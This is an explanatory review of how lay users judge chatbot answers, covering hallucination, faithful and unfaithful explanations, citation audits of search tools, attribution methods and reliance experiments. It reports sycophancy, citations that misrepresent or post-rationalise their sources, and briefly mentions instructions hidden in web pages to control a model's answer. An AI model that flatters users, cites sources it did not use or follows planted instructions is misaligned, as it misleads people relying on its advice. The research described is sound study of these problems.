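# Explanations of AI answers for non-experts: evidence, uncertainty, brittleness and persuasion

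## What makes an explanation useful to someone without technical training?

An explanation of an AI answer is anything that appears with the answer to help a person judge it, such as a source, a confidence figure, a set of reasons or a warning. Computer scientists have worked on explanations since the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s, mostly for other specialists. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now reply in ordinary language to anyone who types a question, and people ask them many questions they used to take to a doctor or a financial adviser.

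*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they use chatbots for some health purpose. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Money questions are less common. Kemp's Gallup study, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, found that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it, although no more than three in ten adults have even some confidence in its expertise. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority does not regulate general-purpose AI, according to its own publication *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*.

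KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, found that 56% of adults feel confident they can tell whether health information from a chatbot is true or false. Among people who use chatbots for health at least monthly, the figure is 69%.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. On their own, the AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group who mostly used web searches and what they already knew. This was partly because people left out symptoms, and partly because they were bad at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an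 average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people then listed as their own conclusion, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The likely reason, given in *What's the Difference?* (2026), is that lay users have no training in weighing one diagnosis against another, so they have few independent grounds for checking a recommendation and are easily swayed by it. The models in the experiment date from 2024 and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't obviously make people better at choosing among their suggestions.

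### Four things the person needs to know

Someone with a terrible headache and a stiff neck might ask a chatbot whether it can wait until morning, and be told that this is probably a migraine and that rest in a dark room should help. They can't check the medical reasoning, but they could judge the answer much better if they knew what it is based on, how uncertain it is, whether a small change in the question would change it, and whether the chatbot is steering them.

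An answer may rest on a clinical guideline, a stranger's forum post, or no document at all. It may also rest on an unstated assumption, such as that a headache came on slowly. Unstated assumptions are common. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that left out what they referred to. Of 471 attempted answers, only 27 named the assumption or pointed out the gap before going on.

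The wording of an answer gives little indication of how certain it is. In the same experiments, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, so most errors read much like most correct answers. A numerical confidence level might be more informative than wording, provided it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right.

The headache example comes from two real conversations in which Bean and colleagues found that participants had sent nearly the same message describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain. One participant got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. Researchers use the term "brittleness" when an answer changes because of differences in the question that should not matter. Neither participant could have noticed the problem, because each saw only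 one conversation.

Someone who is already enthusiastic about an investment fund might ask a chatbot whether to move their savings into it. If the question shows that enthusiasm, the model may lean towards yes simply because the person hopes to hear it. This tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the facts is called sycophancy. A reply could also lean towards whatever benefits the company that runs the chatbot. Both kinds of steering may look like neutral advice.

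### Why fluent text can be false

A large language model, the program inside a chatbot, writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every word or fragment that could come next, then picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings. Developers first set these in a stage called pretraining, by having the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusting the settings to reduce its errors.

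OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that nothing in that exercise marks a sentence as true or false. The model gets examples of what people write and learns to continue them. Spelling and grammar follow regular patterns that turn up millions of times, so models rarely get them wrong. The side effects of an uncommon drug, or the fees on one pension, may appear in the text only once or twice, and no one could infer them from patterns elsewhere. The model can still produce a well-formed sentence with a plausible figure in it. A confident falsehood of this kind is usually called a hallucination.

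Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain hallucination by relating it to a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. If a model cannot tell the two apart on some subject, statistical pressure in pretraining will lead it to generate some invalid ones. They attribute the problem's persistence through later training to the way developers grade their models. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of guessing a date correctly. On a test that awards a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, the guess earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and the model would do better to admit it didn't know. Most leading tests use the first kind of marking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* version of the work,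 *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledge that looking things up and other remedies help, but find that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models.

Human preferences add to the problem. After pretraining, developers adjust a model towards replies that human raters prefer, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews competing accounts of hallucination, notes that raters demonstrably prefer replies that agree with them. It also reports that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. But these signals are hard to convey in a form that readers can use.

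The same process produces true and false answers with equal polish, but people read polish as a sign of quality. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that citations, tidy structure and an assertive tone mimic an expert's manner and lead users to mistake style for reliability. Consistent with this, lay participants in the earlier study *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors.

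### Tools that engineers built for engineers

Explainable AI has many techniques, but most suit people whose problems differ from those of a reader without technical training. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, 2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations to find out who was using explanations of individual predictions. The users were mostly the engineers who had built the models, and they were looking for faults.

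The most common tool was the feature-importance score. For a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay, it assigns each input (income, age, missed payments) a number showing how much that input raised or lowered the prediction. The most popular version, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. It averages how much the model's output changes when an input is added to each possible combination of the others. An engineer who sees a high score on an input that should be irrelevant can use that information to fix the model. But the scores are of little use to a borrower, who mostly wants to know whether the prediction is right and can't learn that from them.

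Organisations had several reasons for keeping these charts internal. Bhatt and colleagues heard that the explanations often clashed with what subject experts believed, partly because the models had picked up coincidental patterns in their data. Some kinds of explanation took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some risked leaking private data. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted explanations to achieve.

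The charts may not have served engineers well either. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which eleven AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular charting tools to inspect a model. The tools helped them spot some gaps in the data, but the professionals also over-trusted and misread the charts, even when the researchers had doctored the output so it made no sense. Tim Miller, who studies how people use AI, told the magazine that "the inmates are running the asylum," meaning that experts had been designing explanations for people like themselves.

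*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared how people with and without a background in AI responded to three robots making identical moves through an obstacle course. One robot gave reasons in plain English, another only described each move, and the third showed the raw numbers that determined its choices. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, especially the people with AI training. Technical education evidently doesn't protect people from being swayed by an impressive-looking display, so simplifying a chart isn't enough to make it a good explanation for the public.

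### Faithful and plausible

Chatbots can now supply plain-English reasons on request, but those reasons may not be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it correctly reports what led the model to its answer, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. An explanation can have either property without the other. A model that has learned from human-written justifications will write plausible justifications, but nothing in that training ensures that they match the computation that produced the answer.

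Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge takes to be the model's own. If the reasons are convincing but unfaithful to how the model made the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no reasons at all, since the real basis might be something no court would allow. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. A reader's approval therefore measures how plausible an explanation is, not how faithful.

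Researchers cannot check faithfulness directly either. One indirect test is to delete the words that an explanation marks as decisive and see whether the model's answer changes. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. Because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend asking whether it is faithful enough for a given use, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing.

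### Overreliance and the acceptance gap

Apart from whether an explanation is faithful to the model, it matters what people do with the answer. Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind, so a hurried person may follow advice they only half trust. Underreliance means rejecting an answer that is right, which can also do harm, as when someone ignores correct advice to go to hospital. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cautions that a high rate of acceptance does not show appropriate reliance. If a system is usually right, people who accept every answer will do well simply by complying, without telling right answers from wrong ones.

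Some researchers use a stricter measure of over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a scheme in which people answer first, then see the AI's advice, and count as over-relying only if they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. This isolates the influence of the advice, but it fits the person with the headache less well, because they have no first answer to switch from.

A simpler measure suits that person better. The acceptance gap is the share of right answers that a person accepts minus the share of wrong answers that they accept:

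acceptance gap = (right answers accepted ÷ all right answers) − (wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers)

An explanation helps a person judge answers if it widens the gap between how often they accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Statisticians call this gap Youden's index. It is zero for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin, and 100 percentage points for a perfect judge.

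Suppose a person sees 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, first with no explanation and then with one of two kinds.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 50 (60%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 55 | 10 points |
| Explanation A | 38 of 50 (76%) | 33 of 50 (66%) | 71 | 10 points |
| Explanation B | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 55 | 30 points |

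Explanation A persuades the person to accept more answers whether or not they are right. They accept eight more right answers and eight more wrong ones. Explanation B informs the person, who accepts as many answers as before, but more of them are right. A company that tracked only how often its users accepted answers would prefer A and see no benefit in B.

Real explanations can have the same effect as Explanation A. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers without helping them tell right from wrong. People can also agree with wrong answers more often than right ones before they see any explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people given neither explanations nor sources agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of right ones, though the researchers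 had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

One fair objection to the measure is that real chatbots are right more than half the time on many subjects, which makes Explanation A look better. If 90 answers in 100 are right and the acceptance rates in the table stay the same, the person makes the correct choice about 72 times with A and 69 times with B. A comes out ahead whenever the model is right more than about 81% of the time. But advice to accept every answer would do better still, with 90 correct choices, and it wouldn't explain anything. B gives more protection when the model is wrong, because the person accepts 40% of the wrong answers instead of 66%. How much this protection matters depends on the stakes, which the gap ignores by giving equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. For a possible brain bleed, one mistake is much more serious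 than the other, so the two acceptance rates matter as well as the difference between them.

A wide gap also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would judge the answers better, though they would learn nothing about how the model reached them. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful. Presumably, a faithful explanation can also be useless if nobody can follow it.

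### Two senses of persuasion

Persuasion here means changing a person's belief or choice, by good reasons or bad, and it happens at two scales. At the smaller scale, an explanation persuades someone to accept a particular answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) addresses this kind of persuasion. It treats plausibility as another name for persuasiveness, the power to convince people of a prediction whether or not the prediction is right, and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. The acceptance gap detects this kind of persuasion only if someone knows which answers were right. Researchers in an experiment know this, but people at home don't, so they can't work out their own gap.

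At the larger scale, a whole conversation can change someone's opinion or choice, such as how to vote, whether to leave a job, or whether to put savings into a fund. Often there is no known correct answer to check against. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that overreliance is harder to detect when people defer to a model on life choices or ethical judgements, and that it may matter more there. Changing someone's mind is not wrong in itself, and good doctors do it daily. It becomes manipulation when its aim is hidden or it bypasses the person's judgement. A conversation can manipulate someone through omission or flattery without a single false statement, so checking every sentence against a reliable source would not reveal the problem.

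## Do the sources shown with an answer support it, and did the model use them?

The most familiar explanation a chatbot offers is a link. Someone who asks whether a headache can wait until morning may get a reply with links after its sentences, and will probably read them like footnotes, assuming that each page supports the sentence and that the model got the sentence from that page. Either assumption can be wrong. Even when the page supports the sentence, the model may have taken the sentence from somewhere else.

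### How a chatbot comes to cite a page

A language model on its own can draw only on its training. To cite the web, it needs retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches text related to the question and gives it to the model before the model writes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced these steps in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* by recording the data that ChatGPT's website exchanged with its servers between March and July 2026.

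The model first turns the question into search queries. GPT-5.5 Instant's queries never matched the user's wording exactly, and about 70% of its replies to questions in Chinese used only English searches. The search tool then returns a list of pages with extracts, about 23 pages on average for GPT-5.5 Instant. The model reads the extracts, writes its answer and cites some of the pages as sources, usually six or seven. The slower GPT-5.4 Thinking searched in several rounds, narrowing its queries each time, and averaged nearly 12 queries, 74 pages and about eight citations.

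To add citations, developers instruct the model to put a source's code after each factual sentence, and the website turns the code into a link. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how search models assign citations, used an instruction of this kind, which also forbade the model to cite anything it had not received. The model chooses each code much as it chooses any other word, and in this basic design no separate step compares the sentence with the cited page.

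Retrieval seems to stop models from inventing pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) put 651 questions repeatedly to a small OpenAI model through its API, which lets other software send it questions directly. All 22,315 pages the model cited were in its own search results.

A model that can search the web may not do so. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, the small model GPT-5.4 mini searched for only half of its 380 requests. The other replies had no citations, though they averaged more than 1,300 characters.

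Software can also add citations after an answer is written, by searching for pages that resemble each statement and attaching the best match. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that such citations are unfaithful by design, because the answer already existed when the search ran. They can still be a useful check. For example, Google's Gemini app has a "double-check response" feature that highlights parts of a finished reply and shows similar results from Google Search (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). Readers need not mistake those results for the origin of the reply, but an ordinary link after a sentence looks the same whether the page was found before or after the sentence was written.

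Neither approach is clearly better at finding pages that support the text. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on four datasets and found a trade-off between how much of an answer carried citations and how often the citations were correct. The quality of the search mattered most for both approaches.

### Precision and recall

A citation supports a sentence when the cited source contains the same claim. Researchers usually measure support with citation precision and citation recall. Precision is the share of citations that support their sentences. Recall is the share of an answer's factual sentences that have a supporting citation.

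Suppose a chatbot writes ten factual sentences about pension fees and cites one page each for eight of them. A researcher opens the eight pages and finds that six support the sentences that cite them.

citation precision = 6 supporting citations ÷ 8 citations = 75%

citation recall = 6 supported sentences ÷ 10 sentences = 60%

The two sentences without a citation lower recall but don't affect precision. If the chatbot had cited a source only for its safest sentence, it would have scored 100% on precision and 10% on recall, so precision alone can make a tool that cites very little look better than it is.

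Both numbers also weight all sentences equally, regardless of importance. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer about how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. It had several citations for the title, which was already in the question, and none for "three months", which was what the person wanted to know. Neither number measures whether the model chose its pages fairly or whether the answer is true, since a page can support a sentence and still be wrong.

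### What audits of search tools have found

Three audits differ widely on how often sources support the text. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results and found that about one claim in nine has no support. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined the same summaries, but only for health questions. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity.

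| Audit | Questions | What the auditors compared | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview | 98,020 claims, each with all the pages that its overview cited | 89.0% |
| Seo and colleagues | 11,200 questions from 28 online expert forums | 761,495 citations, each with the page it linked to | 69.4% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions | 12,175 statements, each with the pages cited for it | 56.7% |

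Xu and colleagues found that 7.0% of all claims were not mentioned on any cited page, which accounted for most of the failures. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%. For example, one overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source said the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. An AI model checked the claims, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 98 of 100 sampled cases.

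The failure rate of one in nine could be an overestimate. The auditors did not read pages on social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also failed only because the page had changed by the time the auditors fetched it. On the other hand, the test was lenient in that a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page.

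The health audit used questions that people might put to a chatbot, often several sentences long. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. An automated checker passed 47.1% of the cited statements, but it was stricter than human readers. Correcting for this gives the 56.7% in the table, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. The overviews also contained 4,996 factual statements with no citation. Counting these as failures gives a recall of about 40%, excluding statements whose pages the auditors could not open.

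Xu and colleagues had found that 94.8% of claims in Google's health overviews were supported, the highest rate of any subject, but they had only 74 health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues attributed the gap to harder questions and a different checker. People who describe their own symptoms at length are asking something closer to the harder questions, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for them.

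More troublingly, the health audit found little or no relation between citation support and accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues had an AI model grade each overview against a marking scheme written by doctors. Overviews whose statements matched their sources scored no better than the rest, and overviews with no sources scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, against 39.2% for those with sources. On shorter questions, support was related to quality, but only very weakly. On this evidence, a person who accepted the overviews with links and rejected those without would have an acceptance gap of roughly zero. Overviews on high-risk questions, where links might matter most, also lacked them more often (17.6%, against 6.4% on low-risk questions).

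Among the ten models that Seo and colleagues tested, the share of citations that misrepresented the page ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. GPT-5 was near the bottom at 42.3% but was the best at choosing official and other suitable sources, while Claude Haiku took nearly a third of its citations from blogs and social media. The companies have since released newer models, but at any given error rate, an answer with more citations is still more likely to misrepresent a source. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations misrepresented their page, but its typical answer had almost 13 citations, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one that did.

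Readers seldom open the links, and they have little chance of noticing a failed citation from the answer alone. When Seo and colleagues asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it correctly. The models from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations failed.

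These rates may not match what people see on a chatbot's own website, because Seo and colleagues used the APIs. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a chat website and the API behind it cited different sources for the same questions. In *Sources of Truth*, the consumer products showed 15,942 citations, while the APIs returned 10,718.

Earlier tests measured different things, so it is hard to say how much the tools have improved. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search would have returned each original in its first three results. The tools seldom reported that they could not find an article and often gave a wrong answer instead, and some supplied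 invented links or links to copies on other sites. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. These results are weak evidence of whether cited sources support an answer, because a tool that fails to trace an extract can still correctly summarise the pages it does find.

Invented sources now look like a smaller part of the problem. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) put unsolved biomedical questions to three open models. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, though one model made up clinical trial numbers. But of 4,649 genuine citations, only 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% led to the wrong paper. This is harder for a reader to catch than an invented source, because the link works and the paper is usually on a related subject.

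"Deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report, can also introduce errors when one model passes notes to another. In the systems that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced, one model searches, another takes notes and a third writes the report. In one case, the note-taking model had figures from several documents but cited only an OECD report that did not contain them. The writing model copied the figures and the citation. Because the final report matched the notes, the researchers found the error only by checking the original page. Estimates of how accurately such tools cite sources vary with the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists one benchmark on which 78% to 94% of citations were accurate, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

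### A page can support an answer that it did not produce

Suppose a person asks a chatbot for the capital of Germany, and the chatbot answers Berlin and cites a page that says so. That citation would pass every audit above. But the model learned this fact in training, so it may have written the answer without using any page and then picked one that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the page supports the statement and also had a causal influence on it. Attribution is the task of finding out what had that influence.

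Whether a model used the source it cites hardly matters when the question is about the capital of Germany. It matters more when a chatbot bases its answer about a headache on a stranger's forum post but cites a hospital, because the reader then trusts the answer as they would trust the hospital.

One way to look for post-rationalisation is to add a few words of the model's answer to another passage and see whether the model cites that passage instead. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), a small open model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about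 Ledger was still there.

This happened to 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and to 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall, perhaps because the rewards didn't depend on citing the right passage.

Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported a rate of up to 57% for a larger model, but the two figures aren't comparable because Khan and Bhuyan used a different model and counted a case only if the citation moved for the same sentence. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that, once the words are in the cartoon passage, a model told to cite passages containing its statement might reasonably cite that one. The test shows that citations can follow matching words, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

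### Removing a passage to see what changes

A more direct test is to delete a passage and see whether the model would still have written the same statement. This doesn't require a new answer, because the model can recompute the probability of the original statement without the passage by multiplying its probabilities for the individual words.

Suppose the chatbot retrieved a hospital page and a forum post, told the person with the headache "this is probably a migraine", and cited only the hospital page.

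| What the model can read | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Forum post only (cited hospital page removed) | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| Hospital page only (uncited forum post removed) | 0.20 | −1.39 |

The model probably would not have said migraine without the forum post, but it would have been almost as likely to say it without the hospital page. If the hospital page does describe migraine in those terms, the citation to it may pass a support check. It is still not faithful, because the answer depended almost entirely on the forum post.

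Real answers draw on many passages, and removing them one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. It can also mislead when two passages contain the same information, because deleting either one leaves the other in place, so neither appears to matter.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete passages in random combinations instead. Their method splits the retrieved text into parts, usually sentences, and removes a random selection of them, each with a one-in-two chance. It records the probability of the original statement and repeats this with other selections, 32 times or more. Then it fits a simple linear model to the results:

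log-odds of the statement ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each v is 1 if that part of the text was present and 0 if it was removed. Each w is the part's attribution score, which is how much its presence raised the log-odds of the statement, and b is the starting log-odds with nothing retrieved. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The method uses log-odds because they can take any value, as a sum of scores can, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

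In the migraine example, the hospital page would score 0.12 (1.39 − 1.27) and the forum post 2.77, so b would be about −1.51. The linear model then predicts a probability of about 0.18 with both passages removed. If the true probability were much lower, each passage must have been making up for the other's absence, which a plain sum cannot represent exactly. But random deletions include cases where both are missing, so neither would get a score near zero.

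Thirty-two runs can be enough for a long document because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, and the fitting procedure, LASSO, favours solutions in which most scores are exactly zero. In one example the text had 98 sentences, so removing them one at a time would have taken 98 runs. On summaries and question answering with two small models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives they tried, including scoring each passage by its similarity to the statement.

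Attribution can reveal things that a support check would miss. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no source supports the result, but ContextCite can identify the sentence the model misread. It can also find instructions that someone has hidden in a web page to control the model's answer. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, it ranked the hidden text as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time. If the model answered from memory, none of the retrieved text should score highly.

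Measuring how removing parts of a long text affects an answer takes a lot of computation, because a company would have to run its model dozens of extra times for each answer it wanted to explain. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation by using a smaller model in place of the real one, but the smaller the model, the less its scores agree with the original's. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes learning once how a model's attention, its internal weighting of earlier words, relates to the effect of removing them. Scoring each new answer then takes little computation.

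ContextCite is free for developers, but ordinary chatbot users can't run it because it needs the model's probabilities and control over what the model reads. The search tools in the audits above show links but not how much each page affected the answer.

### Matching an answer to the training text

When a model answers from its training data rather than from web pages, removing the pages doesn't show where the answer came from. OLMoTrace searches the training data for the answer's exact words. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built it for its own OLMo models, whose training text is public. The largest model's training text contains 3.2 billion documents.

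To search so much text quickly, Liu and colleagues first built an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To look up a phrase, the program goes to its place in the alphabetical order and checks the neighbouring entries. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the longer and rarer ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the conversation.

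*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One match with the training text ends at "when she won the 1988", and the next starts at "Eurovision Song Contest". Since the program always looks for the longest possible match, the complete sentence presumably doesn't appear in the training text, and the model put it together from pieces that do.

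People can use the matches to check facts. If OLMo's answer includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, they can open a training document with the same words and often follow a link to the original web page. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. A common phrase might appear in thousands of documents. The program shows ten of them at random, and the model would very likely have written the same thing without any one of them. The fact might also have come from documents that word it differently, which an exact-word search can't find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) showed this with computer code. Renaming the variables broke up the matching stretches, and for longer passages OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

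Showing that a training document caused an answer would require retraining the model without that document and checking whether the answer changed, which isn't feasible for every query. Some methods estimate the result without retraining. *TRAK* (2023) tried to find the training examples that cause a model to state a particular fact, but in a model given extra training on a limited set of abstracts. Liu and colleagues consider the classical version of such methods unworkable for training data of trillions of words.

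Matching takes comparatively little computing power. OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds per answer on a single server with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no specialised AI chips. Anyone can try it on the Allen Institute's public website, the Ai2 Playground. It could work for any chatbot whose operator has the full training text, but most companies keep theirs private, so outsiders cannot build the same tool for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

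## Do people look at the evidence, and does it help them catch errors?

Readers have to open a cited page to find out whether it supports the answer, and sometimes the page also lets them check whether the answer is true. Several experiments have recorded whether people open cited pages and whether doing so makes them better at rejecting wrong answers.

### Reasons, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI system. They weren't told that it was right only half the time. Some replies contained only the answer, while others added a paragraph of reasons, three links, or both. The reasons were post-hoc explanations, because the researchers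 had asked ChatGPT to justify both the right and the wrong answer to each question. They preregistered the experiment, recording their design and planned analysis before collecting data.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
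| Reasons and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Giving reasons made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. It also discouraged follow-up questions. After a wrong answer, 65% of people wanted to ask one when no reasons were given, but only 28% did when reasons were given.

Links led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates widened by about 16 points, though it had been very small without links on these deliberately difficult questions. Even with links, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

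Three of the twelve paragraphs that defended a wrong answer contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the reasons were contradictory, compared with 83.3% when they were consistent. The contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

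### Was it the link or the click?

Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. People clicked a link in about 26% of the replies that had any. Links may therefore have helped merely by being there.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 points |
| Links, none clicked | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 points |
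| Links, at least one clicked | 81.7% | 63.0% | 18.7 points |

Links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about eight points overall. Slightly more than half of that drop came from the quarter of cases in which people clicked. The rest came from cases in which they didn't, so links may have had some effect even unopened, but the difference between unclicked links and no links is small enough that it could be due to chance. It's also hard to see how unopened links would help. If they simply made a reply look more credible, people should have accepted more wrong answers. The researchers suggest that links may prompt slower, more careful thought, but people who didn't click spent 1.08 minutes on a question, hardly more than the average of 1.02 minutes without links.

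The 19-point gap among people who clicked is also hard to interpret because people chose when to click, and those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. A better test would give some people links that don't open and require others to read the pages.

Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source, which they could know only by reading the source. Others wrote that sources made an answer seem more credible, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources. Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When its wrong answers came without reasons, links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The linked pages in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. If citations were as unreliable as those in the audits of search tools, the extra confidence could easily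 do harm.

### Who checks, and which answers

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US AI users, and most said they verify answers at least some of the time. The people interviewed thought sources were very important but complained about the effort of checking them.

Observed behaviour shows less checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine real chatbots, without mentioning the references. For every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references. They engaged most with ChatGPT's, hovering over about 22% and clicking 12%. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the low rates are consistent with the larger experiment.

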